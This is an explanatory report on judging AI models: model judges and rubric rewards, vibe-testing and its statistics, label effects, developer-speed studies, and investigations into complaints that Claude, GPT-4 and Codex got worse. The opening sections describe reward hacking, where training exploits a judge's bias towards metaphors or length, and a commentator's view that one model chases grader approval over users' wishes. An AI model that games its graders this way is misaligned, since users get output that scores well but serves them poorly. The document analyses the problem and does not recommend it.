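A judge's mistakes matter more when a developer trains a model on the judge's scores. Suppose a model writes 100 letters to Maria, and the judge's score for each is the letter's real quality plus an error that comes from overrating metaphors. If quality and error are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of one point, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the highest-scoring letter will be about 3.5 points above average. On average, only half of that lead is real quality, and the other half comes from the judge overrating metaphors.

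The same arithmetic explained how a company can gain by testing ten copies of a model on Arena. There the error was luck, and new votes removed it, but a judge that overrates metaphors will keep overrating them. Training also repeats the selection thousands of times, and each round makes the winning habits more common. Eventually the letters may have little room for real improvement, while the model can always add another metaphor. The judge's scores keep rising, but readers stop noticing any benefit or begin to dislike the result. Training on users' ratings carries a similar risk, because users have weaknesses as judges too.

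Training against a model judge doesn't have to end this way. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model this way to write better research plans. They took research goals from published papers and had a model turn each paper into a ten-item rubric. The model in training was given only the goal. The judge was a copy of that model from before the training. It was also given the rubric, which made checking a plan easier than writing one. It counted an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

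In early trials, the plans became much longer, because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy each rubric item and because model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. The researchers then limited the length of the final plan but not the reasoning before it. Machine learning experts who had played no part in the training spent 225 hours comparing plans, and preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the rubric items. A similar rubric for fiction would be harder to write, since a published story doesn't come with a list of things that any good alternative must contain.

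Some users still see the problem in current models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and he doesn't trace the behaviour to a particular training method.

### Judging research proposals

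AI companies would also like models to judge research ideas, because that would let them automate more research. Even experts struggle to recognise good ideas in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of researchers other than their discussion partner only 53% of the time. After the discussions, strongly held preferences matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear.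 They estimate that another expert would agree with that researcher 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. This estimate is approximate because the two proposals in a pair often had different readers.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would probably score close to 60%. Fable 5's result is therefore only weak evidence that it can judge proposals, though its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

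Two biases account for some of the errors. Reversing the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This seemed to drive 42% of the models' explanations when both proposals answered the same question, and 5% when the questions were different. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs affected. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%.

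One commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each one, including the discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. More time might well change both the researchers' preferences and the models'.

Language models are also unreliable judges of whether an idea is new. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes in the set-up can produce very different verdicts.

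Models do much better when they can try their ideas out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems with measurable results. The model chose each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the outcome to choose the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert, needing less than half as much computing to reach the same score. It could change its plan when an experiment failed, but a model comparing two proposals in *TASTE* gets no such feedback.

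## How do people test models informally, and how reliable is one person's impression?

Most people choose a model for everyday work by trying a few of their own tasks and picking the one whose answers they prefer. This is called vibe-testing, and until recently researchers knew little about how people do it. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed users, collected published comparisons, and then tried to automate the process.

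In a survey of 51 people, 82% had vibe-tested a model, or tried it out informally. They most often gave it tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. Of all respondents, 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested, and they most often said benchmarks missed how well a model fit their workflow and style. But the respondents volunteered through posts on sites such as X and Reddit, 92% used AI every day and only 6% were non-technical, so the survey can't show how common vibe-testing is among ordinary users. Respondents could also answer yes after a single surprising model in several years, so the 86% figure doesn't show that benchmarks are usually wrong.

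### What people test and what they look for

Itzhak and colleagues also gathered 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. A typical example is Tom's Guide's *I just tested ChatGPT-4.5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 7 prompts*, in which one reviewer picks the winners. The researchers chose two language models by vibe-testing, used them to extract the individual tests, and checked the results by hand. Their searches included words such as "feels" and "vibes", so the collection shows what kinds of test exist but not how common each kind is.

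They found seven things that testers vary in their prompts. Someone testing two models on the letter to Maria decides what kind of task to set, how demanding to make it, how much real context to include, what role or audience to specify, what to leave unsaid, how strict to make the limits, and whether to paste in earlier emails.

Another eleven things concern the answers and how she compares them. She may look for correctness, clarity and the right tone. She may also notice whether she could send the letter without editing it, whether the model asks about Maria's religion or just guesses, whether it resists when she wants something shorter, and whether a second attempt is as good as the first. Most benchmarks record none of the last four.

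### A vibe test without the user

Itzhak and colleagues then built software that imitates a particular user's vibe test. It starts from a short description of the user, such as an undergraduate with limited Python experience who wants clear, well-explained code. A language model turns this into a profile of how the user would phrase requests and what they value in an answer. A model then rewrites a standard coding problem as that user might put it. Two models answer the rewritten problem, and other models judge the answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, including clarity and fit with the user's work. If only one answer passes the problem's automatic tests, it wins. Otherwise the software combines the judges' choices, giving more weight to the qualities this user cares about.

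The table shows how often GPT-5.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on 100 short Python problems.

| Wording of the problem | GPT-5.1's wins, beginner profile | GPT-5.1's wins, advanced developer profile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3% | 91% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the user | 77% | 58% |

The neutral rewording made little difference, so the shift came from the personal details rather than the rephrasing. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code at length, like a tutor. The standard wording didn't indicate that a beginner would read the answer. Even adding one to three words, as in "Write a simple function", raised GPT-5.1's share from 3% to 16%.

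Very little of this was about whether the code worked. When the researchers recorded a tie for every problem that both models solved, 94% of the beginner's comparisons on the standard wording were ties.

Model judges made all of these choices, and two of the three judges were the models being compared. Leaving those two out hardly changed the beginner's result, which went from 7% to 72%. The human checks on the rewritten prompts were inconclusive, which is a more serious problem. Six graduate students judged answers from two other comparisons, GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Pro against its much smaller Gemma 3 4B, not the one in the table. On standard prompts, they agreed with the model judges about nine times in ten, although the researchers had picked pairs of answers on which at least two judges agreed. On the rewritten prompts, they agreed with the judges on half the pairs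 and with one another on 40%, no better than chance. That sample had only eight pairs, and some students admitted to skimming the long answers. Personal wording clearly changed the model judges' preferences, but nobody has shown that it would change a real beginner's preferences as much.

### The pelican on a bicycle

Some people give the same prompt to every new model. The best known of these prompts is probably Simon Willison's "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", which he gave to 16 models in *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024). An SVG is a picture written as code that describes shapes, so a model that produces only text can still draw one. Willison said he chose the prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG of a pelican on a bicycle existed for the models to have learned from.

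He makes only modest claims for the test. According to a summary of his talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he had counted 30 significant model releases in six months and found benchmark scores and leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying. He wanted a personal test that was easy to interpret. Anyone can see whether the pelican is on the bicycle, and readers can compare drawings from different years because the prompt never changes.

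Asking a model to draw an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle is now a famous enough test for AI companies to train for it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, points out that a model trained on the existing examples would draw some very strange pelicans. He jokes that he is really trying to trick companies into spending vast sums on cheating until he gets a good picture. A company could also train its models to draw SVGs in general, which would improve the pelican even if the models' other abilities stayed the same.

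A useful personal test may apply to only one part of a job. In *On GPT-4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Eleanor Konik asks models to outline a 50-chapter book, and that GPT-4.5 did worse at this than OpenAI's o1-pro, a model that reasons before answering. Mowshowitz suggests using a reasoning model for the outline and GPT-4.5 for the text. If he is right, someone who relied on Konik's test would choose the wrong model for most of the writing.

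### Why five prompts are too few

Even a well-chosen test can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of the prompts a user might try. That is a larger advantage than the leader of Arena's text ranking had over the 15th-place model in November 2026. In a test of five prompts, A loses if it wins only two, one or none of them:

P(A loses) = 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

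So the better model loses about 32% of the time. The table gives the chance of a wrong result for other numbers of prompts and for a model that is better on only 55% of prompts.

| Prompts in the test | Better model loses (better on 60%) | Better model loses (better on 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 5 | 32% | 41% |
| 7 | 29% | 39% |
| 25 | 15% | 31% |
| 101 | 2% | 16% |

A lopsided score isn't much more reliable. If two equally good models are compared on five prompts, one of them will win at least four 38% of the time.

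The calculation also assumes that the user chooses the number of prompts beforehand. In practice, people often stop when they feel they have seen enough. Suppose a user expects the new model to be better and stops as soon as it is ahead. If the models are equally good, the new one will still take the lead within the first five prompts 69% of the time.

Small tests work well when the difference is large. A model that is better than another on 95% of prompts would lose a five-prompt test about once in a thousand tries. A few prompts were enough to show that GPT-4 wrote better than the models of 2019, but a few prompts can't reliably show which of two leading models is better today.

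### Karpathy's poll

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, was testing new models in this way and publishing his impressions. His "quick vibe check" of xAI's Grok 3 took about two hours and included the pelican (Willison, 2025). When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later that month, Karpathy thought everything was about 20% better than in GPT-4, but he couldn't point to a single large improvement. Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes him recalling the same problem at an earlier hackathon, where people looked for concrete prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5.

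This time he let the public check his impression. He picked five amusing prompts that tested the abilities he thought had improved, and posted an answer from each model on X with a poll. According to his announcement, reproduced in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*, he kept the models' names hidden for eight hours. The results below come from *GPT-4.5* (2025), an Investing.com article.

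| Prompt | Share of votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| A dialogue in which GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4 and GPT-4 replies | 56% |
| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient myth | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic, retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with imposter syndrome | 36% |

Voters preferred the older model on four of the five. Karpathy was surprised, because he had found GPT-4.5 better in every case. According to TBPN Digest (2025), he attributed the difference to "high taste", meaning that he could perceive qualities most voters missed.

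Karpathy may have been right. Professionally trained writers also disagreed with general readers about AI prose in the experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues. But those writers judged without labels and agreed with one another fairly well, whereas Karpathy knew which answers came from the new model, and other experienced users didn't all share his view. The writer Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems stark and obvious. Mowshowitz, who thinks GPT-4.5 has good taste in general, sided with the voters on all but one pair, though in three cases he thought both answers were bad. He also warns that "taste" can become circular if it just means whatever people with taste prefer. A better test would be to have several experienced readers choose blind and check whether they pick the same answers.

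The number of voters doesn't make up for the small number of prompts, because everyone judged the same five pairs. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, which is newer than the model it faced in Karpathy's poll, on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the category. If GPT-4.5 won 57% of prompts like Karpathy's, it would still win at most one of five about 11% of the time, so he may have picked unlucky prompts.

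In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Karpathy wrote that he had turned to vibe checks because he no longer trusted the standard benchmarks. But he feared that vibe checks were misleading too, because they used small samples and left "too much opportunity for confirmation bias". He concluded that he didn't really know how good the current models were.

### What a label does to a reader

People who test a model informally usually know its name, its price and what others think of it. Experiments with authorship labels give some idea of how much this knowledge can affect their judgment. When Haverals and Martin swapped the labels on literary passages, people's choices between them shifted by almost 14 points. Language models showed a stronger bias towards writing labelled as human, and this bias persisted when Haverals and Martin described the AI author as "award-winning".

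But another experiment found that the author label had no reliable effect on ratings. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw a human author's name, some saw Claude's, and some saw none. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences could easily be chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty for the AI label.

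The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They estimated that the supposed human had spent 148 minutes on it and the AI 6 minutes. Readers who gave longer estimates also tended to enjoy the story more. Perhaps effort impresses people, or perhaps people who enjoy a story assume that someone worked hard on it.

The label's effect also varied between readers, which the average doesn't show. Those with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written than the same story labelled as human-written, while those with a high opinion of AI showed no such gap. This variation matters more for a single reviewer, who is usually either an enthusiast or a sceptic, than for a large survey, which can average over both.

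In experiments by Festor and colleagues, the text of relationship advice affected people's ratings more than its label did, although the researchers had expected the label alone to determine the ratings. Together these results suggest that a label can tip a close comparison but is unlikely to make a clearly bad answer look good. Comparisons between two leading models are usually close, so labels may still affect them.

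Labels can also affect how people judge two AI models. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a large model and a small "eco-friendly" one. Those who chose the small model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, which Klesel and Messer call a placebo effect. But because participants chose their own model, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Advertising may also influence early reactions to any heavily promoted release, which is one reason an anonymous developer built a site for comparing GPT-5 and GPT-4o blind, as VentureBeat reported in August 2025.

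### Feeling faster

Impressions of quality are hard to disprove, but researchers can check impressions of speed by timing the work. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

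The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. Even at the time, METR (2025) thought the more robust lesson was that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI".

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

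METR judged the data too unreliable to measure the speedup, but after talking to participants it believed AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. So developers' feeling of being faster may have been wrong in early 2025 and right by early 2026, and they couldn't have told the difference from the feeling alone.

Developers' expectations were somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI, compared with 6% overall. People may be better at judging where AI helps most than how much it helps.

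Speed is also harder to judge than it seems, because a developer who has just finished a task with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Impressions are probably more reliable when a person can compare two things directly, such as two letters side by side, than when one of them is a guess or a memory, as in most complaints that a model has got worse.

### What impressions catch

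For some purposes, such as judging how a model performs over long use, an impression is still the best evidence available. A user quoted by Mowshowitz compares testing a model to interviewing a job candidate, whose real quality shows only after a few months of work. Another, Aaron Ng, found GPT-4.5 still coherent after two days of a single conversation covering many topics. An arena vote after one or two replies can't measure that, and neither could the software built by Itzhak and colleagues, which evaluated only single answers and didn't check consistency across attempts.

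Ng also said that anyone who talked to GPT-4.5 for long enough would agree that it was the best model. But people who dislike a model tend to stop talking to it, so its long-term users are mostly people who liked it from the start. METR's experiment had a similar selection problem, because it lost the developers who were keenest on AI.

Informal testing is also good for judging whether a model suits a particular person. A user writing to her friend Maria can tell when a letter sounds too formal for their friendship, and no expert panel can overrule her. If she has sent ten of a model's letters with hardly any editing, that is good evidence that the model suits her. It is much weaker evidence that the model would suit her brother, who writes to different people and phrases his requests differently.

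Informal testers also find faults nobody had thought to test for. Willison used his pelican prompt to see how well GPT-4.5 could draw, but he also noticed that the response took 112 seconds. Christoph Heilig found GPT-5's meaningless metaphors by reading its stories, after a model judge had given GPT-5 a top score. Mowshowitz, who knew of no systematic way to measure what was new about GPT-4.5, recommends looking closely at small details, especially behaviour that earlier models didn't show.

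A user may find a fault such as an invented memory after reading only a letter or two, but she needs to read more to compare how often two models make that mistake. If one model invents memories in two-thirds of its letters and the other in one-third, she would probably have to read dozens of letters to tell reliably which does it more often.

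## When users say a model has got worse, are they right?

A user likes the letters a model writes for her in January. By June they seem flat, and she posts that the company has ruined the model. She is comparing today's letter with her memory of an older one, and her complaint could have at least four causes.

The company may have replaced the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, while keeping the product's name. Or it may have kept the weights and changed something around them, such as the standing instructions, the servers or how long the model reasons before answering. Such changes can matter a lot. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the same model's scores in different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 22 points between two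 scaffolds, though Gemini 3 Pro's varied by only 4 points across four scaffolds.

She may also have been unlucky, because models generate text partly at random. Suppose a coding agent fails one task in ten, and 100,000 people each give it five tasks a day. On an average day, about 860 of them will see it fail at least three of the five. Most will have had better days, and some will sincerely report that the agent got worse overnight.

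Finally, the user's standards may have risen. When many people thought GPT-4 was getting worse, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were noticing more of its flaws because the novelty had worn off.

### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began to report worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company found these reports hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback, and started to investigate only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. It found three faults, all in the systems that run the models and none in the weights.

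From August 5, one fault sent a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. The share grew from August 29 and peaked at 16%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic corrected the routing on its own service on September 4, but the fix did not reach Google's cloud until September 16 and Amazon's until September 18, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

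The other two faults began in late August and affected how the software picked the next token. A wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could include Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the setting on September 2. The other fault was in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips. It mishandled a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens and sometimes dropped the most probable one. This affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests until early September, and Anthropic rolled back the change for the older Opus 3 on September 12.

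The routing fault also helps explain why users disagreed so much. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and once that happened, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One developer could therefore get poor responses all afternoon while a colleague using the same model noticed no problem.

Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it find and isolate the bugs. Many users had suspected that it was quietly serving a cheaper version of the model at busy times. Willison (2025) quotes its denial: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't check that, but the three faults fit the timing of the complaints fairly well. Reports began in early August, when the routing fault started, and multiplied in late August, when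 that fault spread and the other two began.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints was about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes the company had made to the product. Again, the weights were the same, and developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) weren't affected.

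In the earliest change, on March 4, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. Some users began to report that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7.

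A second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning as a record of why it made each edit. To save time and money, Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the software deleted it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which probably explains separate complaints about reaching usage limits too soon. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

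Then, on April 16, Anthropic added an instruction for its wordy new model, Claude Opus 4.7, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing instructions line by line, and one test showed a 3% drop from this line. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

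The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic wrote that at first neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced what users described. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the reasoning bug from staff, and code reviews and automated tests had missed it too. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems", although the problems weren't in the models themselves.

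Users can correctly notice that a model has changed but misidentify what changed. The most detailed complaint came from a director of AI infrastructure at the chip maker AMD, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions from January to early April. According to Rentier Digital, a personal blog, the median length of the model's visible reasoning had fallen from 2,200 characters to 600, and the number of files it read before editing had fallen from 6.6 to 2.0. StanAngeloff brought the complaint to the forum Hacker News in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied there that a February update had begun hiding the reasoning without reducing it.

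If so, the fall in reasoning length is weak evidence, because the records may no longer include all of it. Hiding the reasoning wouldn't change how many files the agent opened, so that number is harder to dismiss. The file count is consistent with the lower effort setting, but it came from one group's projects, and a change in their work could have contributed.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known early dispute over whether a model had got worse shows how much the choice of test matters. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, so the model had changed. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on questions such as whether 17,077 is a prime number.

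The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that a model could get a perfect score on such a test by always answering yes. They tried 500 composite numbers, which aren't prime, and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The revised paper included both kinds of number. The table converts the revised results into the share of each kind that GPT-4 got right.

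| Numbers tested | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version looks almost completely worse than the March version on a test with only primes, but much better on one with only composites. The March version still got 70.4% of composites right, so it wasn't just guessing "prime" every time. Narayanan and Kapoor had used harder composites, leaving out any with a factor below 30. The March version could probably recognise easy cases, such as even numbers, without being able to test a difficult one properly.

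Much of the overall drop came from one change in behaviour. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version mostly replied with just yes or no. Without the step-by-step request, even the March version scored only 59.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, meaning what it does with a particular prompt. They saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability.

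A change in behaviour can be just as disruptive for a user. In another test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra text around the code. A person could delete that text in seconds, but an application that ran the output automatically would break. Other results were mixed, and GPT-4 improved considerably on questions that required looking things up in several steps. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou, one of the paper's authors, said it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

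### Codex in late 2025

OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, had a less clear-cut result than Anthropic's two. Complaints had increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. OpenAI saw no sign of a decline in its main product statistics or in its staff's use, but it had a team of engineers spend a week looking for one full-time. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found several small causes but no single large one.

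The engineers checked whether users served by particular hardware or software versions were less likely to return. Some older machines performed slightly worse in tests, and OpenAI removed them. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Two stray line breaks in the text sent to the model made no difference.

People had also started to use Codex differently. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex compacts it, which means replacing it with a summary and continuing from there. More sessions now included compaction, and tests confirmed that results got worse each time it happened. Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools. Someone who moved from short tasks to day-long conversations could therefore see a real decline even if OpenAI hadn't changed the model. This doesn't quite match any of the four causes, because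 the user changed how she used the model rather than her standards.

The investigation also missed a fault. In Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*|

According to a developer's account of tracking down the fault, the cause was a security feature that silently removed some settings whenever Codex ran another program. On certain computers, those programs could no longer find the fast mathematical libraries or graphics chips they relied on. In one of the developer's tests, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7. The fault had shipped on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Fitch reported it on January 8, 2026, with instructions for reproducing it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

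Users with those computers were right that Codex was slow, although the model was the same. But the fault can't explain the complaints from September, and most users didn't have the affected set-up.

### When the model stays the same and the verdict changes

None of these cases shows how often people would complain about a model that hadn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, by Chen and colleagues, comes closest to answering that. It uses 1,260,967 blind votes cast on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Both models in each vote were frozen, meaning each was either a dated version that its maker had promised not to change or a model with fixed, downloadable weights.

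The study describes a vote with three numbers. Two of them, q_A and q_B, are the quality of the answers as the voter sees them. The third, r, is the voter's threshold, the lowest quality they will accept. The voter rejects both answers if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose a voter rates letter A at 6 and letter B at 5. With a threshold of 5.5, A wins. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the voter will reject both letters, even though A is still better than B. Closer reading can have the same effect. If the threshold stays at 5.5 but the voter now notices the invented dance and lowers A to 5.2, both letters fail. Both changes produce the same vote, so Chen and colleagues call the voter "pickier" in either case.

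To keep the models constant, the analysis compared votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other times. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices between models were much steadier. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January, with a margin of error of about two points. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share of wins had fallen during 2023, but Arena had few votes and few models then.

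Across the whole site, rejections rose only slightly, from 19.4% of votes in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. The newer models were far better, but voters expected more of them. Approval of a model that hadn't changed during those months would have fallen.

### Could something else explain the harsher votes?

After Chen and colleagues accounted for the language, subject, length and difficulty of the prompts, the rise was still 1.57 points a month, so a shift to harder questions doesn't seem to fully explain it. For easy, single-question prompts in English, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

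A frozen model can also be served badly, as Sonnet 4 was in August 2025. A serving fault would often change the length of a model's answers, so the researchers looked separately at pairs of models whose answer lengths had stayed stable, where the rise was 1.16 points a month. The rise also appeared among models from different companies and among open-weight models, which are unlikely to have all developed faults at the same time. Changes to Arena's website didn't explain it either.

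Among 24,508 voters who returned over at least a month, the share of rejections rose by 1.90 points a month, which suggests that the overall rise didn't come only from stricter people replacing enthusiastic early voters. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though with a much wider margin of error. Newcomers also started out stricter the later they arrived, by 1.25 points for each month, perhaps because they had already used better AI elsewhere.

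Voters who had just seen a better model were no harsher in their next vote, which suggests that people's standards rise through long experience rather than from the contrast with the last answer they saw.

The rise was also similar across models, so the rise in pairs without a given model can be subtracted from the rise in pairs with it. Suppose the rejection rate rises 6 points from January to May in pairs that include one model, and 5 points in pairs that don't. Only the remaining point needs an explanation specific to that model. Chen and colleagues made this subtraction for 18 heavily used models, 17 of which had seemed to be getting clearly worse. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

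This correction removes any change that all the models share. That would include the effect of everyone's prompts becoming harder in ways the records don't capture, so the correction doesn't prove that the voters changed. The records contain labels for the prompts and answers but not their text, so nobody could check whether identical answers received harsher votes.

The evidence from returning voters also has weaknesses. The records identify voters by network address, so an office may count as one voter, and one person may count as two if they switch from a laptop to a phone. If a demanding colleague joined the office, the "same voter" would appear to become stricter. Most pairs were also on the site only briefly, and the few that lasted at least six months showed a smaller rise of 1.10 points a month.

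Even so, rising standards seem the best explanation for most of the change, because the rise persisted across so many different checks. We don't know how fast standards are rising now, because the votes end in August 2024 and come from people who like comparing AI models. The votes also don't show what share of forum complaints comes from rising standards.

### What a daily tracker can detect

A fixed set of tasks with automatic marking applies the same standard every time. After Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, an independent group called MarginLab began running Claude Code every day on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* explains that the tests always use the newest release of Claude Code, so they can detect changes in the surrounding software as well as in the model.

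The difficulty is chance. If an agent passes a share p of its tasks, the 95% margin of error after n independent runs is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to a pass rate of 58%.

| Period | Runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | ±13.7 points |
| One week | 350 | ±5.2 points |
| 30 days | 1,500 | ±2.5 points |

An agent with a true pass rate of 58% could easily score 50% one day and 66% the next. Checking every day also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days.

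In late January 2026, the tracker reported that Claude Code's pass rate over the past month was about 4 points below its 58% baseline, and marked the drop as statistically significant. The drop is larger than the monthly margin of error of 2.5 points, but the baseline is an estimate too. If the baseline also came from 1,500 runs, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.6 points, and the drop would be barely significant. If it came from 350 runs, the margin would be 5.8 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

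An Anthropic engineer then said that the company had introduced a fault in Claude Code on January 26 and removed it on January 28. The fault was active for at most three of the 30 days, so to lower the monthly average by 4 points, it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by about 40 points. Even a daily test would have shown a drop that large clearly. Most of the reported drop therefore came from something else, quite possibly chance.

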